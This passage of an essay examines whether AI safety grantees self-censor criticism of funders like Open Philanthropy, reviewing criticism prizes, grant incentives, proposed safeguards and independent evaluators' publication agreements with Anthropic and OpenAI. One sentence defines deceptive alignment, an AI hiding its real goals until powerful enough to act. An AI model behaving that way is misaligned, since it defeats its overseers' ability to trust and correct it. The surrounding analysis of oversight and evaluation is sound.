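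Muehlhauser's point about the hundreds of people who disagree is stronger, because those people disagreed with the funder itself. But someone can doubt that AI is dangerous without saying that a particular grantmaker wasted $5 million. His statement also applied better to Open Philanthropy than to Good Ventures, whose limits on right-of-center policy work became public only when readers asked.

His complaint that criticism of the companies is too rare also supports the skeptics. If a funder wants more criticism than its grantees supply, the grantees must either have misjudged what the funder wants or be holding back for some other reason, such as needing access to the companies' models.

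### How much criticism there already is

The EA Forum contains a lot of criticism. Its tag for criticism of effective altruism had 490 posts when one user checked, and some of the forum's longest arguments are about the largest funders. Nobody has produced conclusive evidence of retaliation, and the funding records of the best-documented critics contain no clear case of it. Skeptics can argue that the forum would have much less criticism if fear were silencing people on a large scale. This is an argument against the third premise, that fear changes what grantees say, and the fifth, that nothing makes up for the loss.

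A critic who writes a blog called *Ineffective Altruism* supported this view in the comments on Ozzie Gooen's *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*. The critic regularly got invitations to speak at EA events because of the blog, and had found effective altruists more open to criticism than many other communities, including academic ones. But the critic had also been frightened at times and couldn't rule out having to change how they spoke to be heard.

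The amount of criticism matters less if the people who could give great critiques stay quiet. Gooen thought they generally did, and that the vocal critics more often had less to lose and less to offer. Funders made him very nervous even though he had done some funding work and knew many of them personally. For people who didn't know them, he wrote, upsetting a funder could "feel like a lifetime ban" from almost all senior positions in EA. He relied mostly on anecdotes, though, and said he wasn't trying to convince anyone that discomfort was a serious problem.

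Another commenter explained how funders could sincerely get the wrong impression. A funder mostly works with people who share its views, and they may feel safe enough to push back on details. People with deeper disagreements say nothing, so the funder concludes that everyone agrees and speaks freely. The commenter knew many people who found longtermism implausible but had decided, rationally in the commenter's view, that it wasn't smart to say so.

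A former funder said that nobody seemed to be asking why Open Philanthropy had given $70 million to the Gates Foundation, which had an endowment of about $55 billion, through a program called the Regranting Challenge. The former funder thought there might be a good explanation, but the only criticism of the program they had seen came from another funder, who didn't need Open Philanthropy's money. One unasked question could easily be an oversight, but it is the sort of thing Gooen's theory predicts.

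Not everyone self-censors. Habryka criticized Open Philanthropy while Lightcone depended on its funding, and the commenter who described the funders' false impression had often criticized parts of EA despite finding it stressful. But people who speak out under those conditions are probably bolder than most.

### Prizes for criticism

Funders have sometimes awarded prizes for criticism of themselves, or at least of ideas they rely on. The second premise looks weaker if criticism can earn money, and the fifth looks weaker if the prizes bring good objections to funders' attention.

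*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, June 2022) offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism. Entrants could stay anonymous, and no judge could veto a winner. One of the judges was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. The organizers awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries.

Three of the winners criticized Open Philanthropy's own work. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of its influential report on when powerful AI might arrive. Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for arguing that its $200 million in grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants in global health and development. Michael Plant won $1,000 for a critique of how it chose causes. Together they received $26,000, or 22% of the prize money.

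However, the FTX Future Fund funded the contest, and no winning entry was mainly about FTX. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, the pseudonymous essay about Bankman-Fried's money mentioned earlier, won nothing, although a judge highlighted it as raising an important risk. The closest winner was an essay on how money can make things worse. It won $1,000, but the judges faulted it for relying on "stylized examples".

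Open Philanthropy ran its own contest the next year, asking for new considerations that could influence its views on when powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be (Schukraft and Favaloro, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, 2023). The prizes totaled $225,000 (Good Ventures, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023).

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) also announced a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had run a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its view of AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research, two months after the tournament ended.

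| Prize | Source of the money | Total | Winners | What the winners criticized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism contest, 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $120,000 | 31 of 341 entries | EA ideas and organizations, including Open Philanthropy, but not mainly FTX |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Good Ventures | $225,000 | 6 of 135 entries | Beliefs about AI risk and timing |
| Forecasting Research Institute prize, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $75,000 | 1 | Beliefs about AI risk and timing |

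The 2023 prizes rewarded disagreement about AI, not about grants. In a forum comment under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft said the winning entries were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges were, which didn't surprise him because the contest sought challenges to Open Philanthropy's views. But skeptical winners won't reassure people like Yudkowsky, who suspected the funder welcomed disagreement mainly from people who thought the danger was smaller.

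Critics disagree about which kind of criticism needs protection. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an excerpt from "Doing EA Better", claims that making deep critiques drastically lowers a person's chances of funding. Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* won $1,000 even though it questioned what the 2022 organizers' announcement implied they would not reward. It also praised the organizers for paying for criticism at all.

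Alexander, in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, gives a reason to value narrower criticism. He could predict the conclusion of a sweeping critique quite well, but before reading Sempere's criminal justice critique, he couldn't have guessed whether it would find the program better or worse than others. If specific criticism is more informative, the 2022 contest paid for some of it. Open Philanthropy also replied publicly to Sempere and wrote that people shouldn't assume all its decisions were correct.

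But no winner criticized AI safety grants the way Sempere had criticized criminal justice grants. That may be because AI safety grants are harder to evaluate, but the contest's rules may also have discouraged it. Vaintrob and colleagues cautioned against criticizing a specific person's actions or motives, especially without asking them first. This is polite, but when one investigator can turn a group down, criticizing the decision means criticizing the investigator. The judges praised Sempere for taking on a powerful organization, though at least one found his discussion of why it had made the grants too speculative and insinuating.

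Prizes are also small compared with grants. The 2022 contest paid an average of $352 per entry, while the grantee in the earlier example expected to lose $80,000 by criticizing its only funder. A prize is unlikely to persuade someone who is afraid of losing a grant, though it might persuade someone who is short of time.

Anonymity helps more. Three second prizes of $5,000 went to critiques of specific organizations, and two of the three authors used names containing the word "anonymous". Their success shows that people will take anonymous criticism seriously. Their anonymity also suggests that even experienced critics with a chance of winning money saw some danger in using their names.

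### Better explanations of silence

Skeptics can accept that grantees rarely criticize funders but deny that fear is the reason. Grantees may instead agree with the funder, be too busy, or expect criticism to change nothing.

Grantees probably often agree with their funders, because people choose to work in AI safety partly for the same reasons that donors fund it. Agreement can't explain why people who privately reject longtermism stay silent, but we know about them only secondhand.

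Lack of time matters because careful criticism takes a lot of it. Suppose a critique would take a week that a director values at $4,000, and that it carries a 3% chance of losing a $320,000 grant, an expected loss of $9,600. Without fear of that loss, the director would write the critique if it benefited the organization by more than $4,000, but the fear raises that threshold to $13,600. Fear therefore explains the director's silence only if the benefit is between those two figures. If most critiques would bring the organizations writing them less than $4,000 in benefit, most would go unwritten even if every grant were secure.

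Fear can still do harm when the benefits of criticism are low. The contest organizers wanted prizes partly because they thought good criticism was already scarce. If a prize or an eager audience raised the benefit to $10,000, a director who was only busy would write the critique, but one who was also afraid still wouldn't.

Critics also have some reason to doubt that criticism will change anything. Schukraft said in the comments on the contest announcement that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton", although Open Philanthropy had picked them as the best challenges it received. Gooen pointed out that decision makers often think very differently from what critics expect, so critics can easily waste a lot of time writing to them. A commenter on his post complained that a well-qualified researcher had received only one or two thoughtful replies to posts on deceptive alignment,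 the possibility that an AI would hide its real goals until it was powerful enough to act on them.

Some criticism does change decisions. One entry in the 2022 contest, which won a $1,000 honorable mention, argued that GiveWell's model of treating children for worms ignored how the benefits fade over time. GiveWell largely agreed and said that making the correction earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The example supports the fourth premise, that unspoken criticism can be valuable, although a numerical error in a charity's model is much easier to check than a mistake in AI strategy.

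Some people who call criticism pointless may be afraid, since "they wouldn't listen" is easier to say than "I was worried about my grant." *Select challenges with criticism and evaluation around EA* discusses how criticism also takes effort and tact for reasons unrelated to money. Gooen mentioned yearly reviews of organizations working on the long-term future that he thought were strong but gave little negative feedback. He attributed this partly to a wish to support colleagues and partly to fear of their resentment.

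### Other sources of money also silence people

Finally, skeptics argue that every researcher depends on someone. Many of the NIH-funded scientists in Kempner's study and many of the professors in FIRE's survey were also careful about what they wrote. The former funder who asked about the Gates grant thought that Open Philanthropy welcomed criticism more than almost any other philanthropy. The lack of honest feedback in their own job had bothered them.

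Employees of AI companies also censor themselves. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 signatories, or 24%, withheld their names. Most of the others were willing to sign as employees, but joining hundreds of colleagues is safer than criticizing an employer alone. OpenAI also used to have departing staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which silenced people more directly than anything grantees have described.

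This comparison is consistent with all five premises, but it challenges the idea that researchers would speak more freely with different funders. It also gives a reason not to single out AI safety donors for a weakness that nearly all funders share.

But a problem can be common and still serious, and other funders work under constraints that private donors don't have. A US government agency generally can't lawfully punish someone for protected speech, and tenure makes it hard to fire a professor for an unpopular article. A private donor can turn down a critic for almost any reason, without explanation.

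A scientist who lives on government grants may be afraid to criticize the government but can criticize Good Ventures freely, and the reverse may be true of a Good Ventures grantee. Each funder would therefore face more criticism in a field that drew on both, even if neither became more tolerant.

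## Safeguards for grantee independence

Most proposed safeguards are meant to weaken the first two of the five premises, that grantees depend on few funders and that they believe criticism lowers their chances of funding. A few are meant to weaken the last, that nothing else makes up for the criticism grantees withhold.

### Promises to critics

The easiest safeguard to adopt is a written promise. After "Democratising Risk" came out in 2021, a forum user suggested that grantmakers promise to consider applicants on equal terms even if they had publicly criticized the grantmakers. This would address the belief that criticism costs grantees money. Open Philanthropy came closest to such a promise with Karnofsky's 2017 remark that he generally didn't think less of critics, and Muehlhauser's 2024 statement that it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Neither statement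 gave rejected critics grounds for appeal, and neither bound Good Ventures.

A funder could let outsiders check such a promise by publishing how many of its critics it renewed. Suppose it normally renews 80% of its grantees, and ten critics come up for renewal. If it treated them like its other grantees, it would renew about eight. The chance of it renewing five or fewer by luck would be about 3%, and the chance of six or fewer would be 12%. It might take years for ten critics to come up for renewal, so a funder could break its promise for a long time before anyone could be confident that it had.

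Another forum user suggested setting aside a fixed share of the money in each heavily funded area for work critical of that area. The user conceded that it can be hard to tell critical work from work that builds on earlier research. The funder would still choose which critics to pay.

### Longer grants and slower exits

A funder can't easily punish a grantee whose money it has already committed. The organization in the earlier example gets $1.6 million a year from one funder. If criticism raises its chance of losing that funder for good by 5 percentage points, the expected loss depends on how long its grant lasts. Speaking out just after a one-year grant begins puts the following two years' money at risk, so the expected loss over three years is 5% of $3.2 million, or $160,000. If the organization has just signed a three-year grant, its expected loss over the same period is zero.

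Just before a renewal, however, the next three years' money is at risk under either arrangement, and the expected loss is $240,000. Long grants therefore mainly make it safer to speak soon after signing. An organization with several funders can reduce the problem by staggering its renewals.

A director with a multi-year, unrestricted grant can spend a week writing a critique, or start a project the funder dislikes, without asking. However, the funder has to keep paying groups that do badly, which leaves less money for new ones. Recent recommendations by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, for Redwood Research and Epoch AI covered two and three years, so it is willing to commit for that long, at least to groups it trusts. It isn't known whether grantees with longer grants criticize their funders more.

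Advance notice and final grants reduce the harm when a funder leaves. When Good Ventures announced its exit in 2024, Wild Animal Initiative had about two years of funding left, and New York University's animal program got an exit grant. Having time to find other donors made these groups less dependent on one funder, though the Navigation Fund's help probably mattered at least as much.

Good Ventures offered this help to groups in areas it was leaving, but a grantee that criticizes its funder is more likely to worry about losing a single renewal. A funder could promise every longstanding grantee it drops, for whatever reason, a final year at half the usual amount. For the organization in the example, this would cut the expected loss of one year's funding from $80,000 to $40,000. The funder would sometimes have to pay for work it had come to think was bad. People have criticized Open Philanthropy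 both for leaving grantees too quickly and for not leaving quickly enough, so some people will object to any notice period.

### Several recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets several people direct a donor's money in the same round. Its "S-Process" works roughly like this:

1. Groups apply, and the fund recruits recommenders to evaluate them.
2. Each recommender enters into the software how valuable the first dollars to a group would be, and how quickly that value would fall as the group got more.
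3. The recommenders discuss the applications in meetings and revise their figures.
4. The donor enters similar figures for each recommender, which determine how much money that person can direct.
5. The software allocates the money in small steps. At each step, a recommender's next dollars go to the group that the recommender values most, given what the group has already received from everyone.
6. The donor reviews the result, may adjust it, and makes the grants.

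A funder with several recommenders can let a group get money if just one of them is enthusiastic. Suppose three recommenders review a critic's application, and each has a 20% chance of refusing because of the criticism. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8%. If they all follow the same friend's advice about the critic, the chance is 20%, the same as with one recommender.

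The process takes a lot of people's time, and conflicts of interest can keep many recommenders from taking part, as they did in Lightcone's case. The donor also keeps much of the power, since he can give less money next time to a recommender who backed his critics. The best evidence for the process is the fund's continued support for Lightcone, though the two organizations work closely together.

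### Endowments

A donor who endows an organization gives it a large sum that the donor can't take back. In the 2024 forum thread, one commenter proposed that Good Ventures endow a legally independent "regranter", which would choose grantees itself. The regranter could spend the money quickly and close, or pay out a little every year. If people objected to a grant, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

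Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, and that his team "politely and quite correctly" told him he was being naive about how critics would respond. He wrote that the world saw him and Tuna as "ultimately responsible for the grants downstream of our decisions", no matter who made the decisions in between. He gave the example of a grant that had led many people in San Francisco to see him as a backer of the district attorney Chesa Boudin. He added that having a second large foundation in the field hadn't protected his reputation, because outsiders associated him with Bankman-Fried's worldview anyway.

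Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still get the blame for an endowed regranter's choices. He also disliked adding layers between a donor and a grant just to hide the connection, because he thought it damaged trust. He had still advocated an endowment many times because it would create a real second funder, but he now thought it was too late. Moskovitz was sympathetic and wrote that they might return to the idea in some years if real plurality proved impossible.

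The two men judged the endowment by different standards. The endowment would do little for Moskovitz's reputation, but the regranter's grantees could criticize him without worrying about their next grant. The second point matters more for grantee independence.

A regranter would need about $400 million to give away $20 million a year forever, if it spent 5% of its endowment annually. Giving the same amount for only ten years would take $200 million or less. The regranter's trustees might become complacent, and nobody outside could replace them. Its grantees might also be afraid of it, so endowing individual organizations would protect them better. Even a gift that the donor can't take back isn't completely safe. Lightcone, for example, returned about half of the money it received from the FTX Future Fund.

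### Caps and refused money

A grantee can protect itself by capping the share of its budget that it takes from any one donor. If it gets *O* from other donors and its cap is *c*, the most it can take from its largest donor is *O* × *c* / (1 − *c*).

Suppose an organization has $600,000 from smaller donors, and a large funder offers it another $1.4 million. If the organization caps any one funder's share of its budget at one half, it can accept only $600,000 of the offer, for a budget of $1.2 million instead of $2 million. With a cap of one third, it can accept only $300,000, for a budget of $900,000. Few directors would give up more than half their budget to be freer to criticize a funder, which is probably why caps suit groups already popular with donors, such as Coefficient Giving's top grantees. The public evidence that varied income makes people bolder is thin, and comes mainly from accounts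 like that of the charity head who could hardly remember deferring to a funder.

Other groups refuse money from donors with a conflict of interest. The Alignment Research Center reportedly did this for a time with Open Philanthropy, though Open Philanthropy apparently recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Muehlhauser wrote that some organizations preferred donors without Open Philanthropy's connections to particular grantees or AI companies, and that his team helped them find other funding. A group that refuses a donor has no grant from that donor to lose, but it may become more dependent on its remaining donors.

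The evaluator METR took no payment from Anthropic for a recent assessment of the company, though it did use free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic directly pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but noted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

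Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. An evaluator could then offend one company without losing its income. The evaluator would be less safe criticizing a practice that all the companies share, unless the companies had no say in who got the money.

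### Disclosure and conflict-of-interest policies

Disclosure lets readers take a tie into account when they judge the work. It is easy to do, but it doesn't change who decides on the next grant. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with staff from some of the companies. Gyges praised METR's candor but thought the ties were too close. Gyges wrote that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered conflicted.

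METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires more than disclosure. Before applying the reasonable-outsider test described earlier, staff write down what each person with a conflict contributed to the assessment. The contribution matters because many readers would mind if an assessor who shared a house with an Anthropic researcher had written the conclusions, but few would if the assessor had only checked the charts.

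The test is weak because insiders have to guess what outsiders would think. METR could describe the conflict to 50 people with no connection to the field and ask them. A stricter policy would exclude some of the people who know most about the models.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund already asks recommenders to recuse themselves over friendships. Funders could protect critics by treating grudges the same way. If an applicant had publicly attacked a grantmaker's judgment, someone else would handle the application. This would give grantees a good reason to worry less about criticizing an individual grantmaker, but it wouldn't help much if the replacement were the grantmaker's close friend.

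### Surveys and complaint channels

Outside organizations can collect criticism that grantees won't put their names to. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit, surveys foundations' grantees confidentially and shows each foundation how it compares with others. A similar survey of AI safety grantees, using the protective methods described earlier, would give funders some of the criticism they are missing. It would cost money and take grantees' time, and a funder with only 30 AI safety grantees might still guess who had written a detailed complaint.

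After "Democratising Risk" was published, one suggestion was to survey scholars anonymously to find out whether they all believed something they were too scared to say. If half of them gave the same answer, those scholars would learn that others agreed with them, and anyone who then said it publicly would stand out less.

Complaints about particular decisions are harder to keep anonymous, because a funder usually can't look into one without knowing which project it concerns. An outside ombudsman could review a dozen grant files at once, so that the grantmakers wouldn't know which grantee had complained. This would work only if the funder let the ombudsman see the files and either overturn a decision or at least publish an objection.

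### What evaluators can publish

Evaluators depend on donors for money and on AI companies for access. Their recent agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are useful examples of how to protect critics, because they specify what a powerful organization can remove from a critic's report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask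 them to delay publication.

The terms of three of the agreements are public in some detail. Transluce described its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Anthropic can redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
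| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator can reveal about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

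The first big test of Anthropic's terms came on November 5, when METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

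The terms did let METR publish a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Redaction had been less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies. METR wrote there that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

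A company can also limit what evaluators see, which leaves it with less to redact. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo had to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with employees not on an approved list. No assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

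*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

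Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it called this right an essential part of the pilot. Meinke criticized OpenAI only weeks into a four-month project, while Apollo still needed OpenAI's cooperation. This is one of the better signs that an explicit right to speak can make a dependent organization more outspoken, although Apollo might have criticized OpenAI without it.

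Transluce can also escalate disputes about access or redactions from its OpenAI contact to executives, and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the complete, unredacted findings. A similar route would be useful to grantees if the board didn't include the donors they were complaining about. Moskovitz, for example, sat on Open Philanthropy's board in 2024.

The AI Evaluator Forum, to which METR and Transluce belong, has tried to set general conditions for such work. Bak-Coleman noted that the model in its open letter resembles resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But those inspectors work for the government, so a plant can't remove them. The letter doesn't bind any company. The forum's AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions, may be more useful because Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions it worked under. Readers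 will then be able to compare conditions across evaluators.

### When funders share opinions

The table shows which safeguards would still work if several funders all disliked the same critic.

| Safeguard | Premise it weakens | Effect if funders share opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to critics | Criticism costs money | Little, unless outsiders can check every funder |
| Long, unrestricted grants | Criticism costs money | Strong until renewal approaches |
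| Notice and final grants | Dependence on few funders | Moderate, because replacements are harder to find |
| Several recommenders | Dependence on few funders | Weak |
| Endowments | Dependence on few funders | Strong for groups that have their own |
| Caps on one donor's share | Dependence on few funders | Weak |
| Refusing conflicted money | Dependence on few funders | Weak, because the remaining donors may react the same way |
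| Disclosure | Nothing makes up for the loss, since readers can look for other views | Mostly better appearances |
| Conflict-of-interest policies | Criticism costs money | Weak unless the replacement really disagrees |
| Surveys and complaint channels | Nothing makes up for the loss | Moderate, if funders act on what they hear |
| Publication rights | Criticism costs money | Moderate for the current report, weak for the next invitation |

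Changing a funder's board can also protect grantees less than it appears to. In 2024, Moskovitz offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board or to expand it so that his vote counted for less. But he wrote that his "apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources", rather than from the organization's structure. If he was right, grantees would have had almost as much reason to worry about his opinion even with him off the board.

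Endowments give the strongest protection, but few donors are likely to give up so much control. Guaranteed final grants would be much easier to adopt. If a funder gave $350 million a year and dropped longstanding grantees that together received 5% of it, paying them half their usual amount for one more year would cost about $9 million, or 2.5% of its budget.
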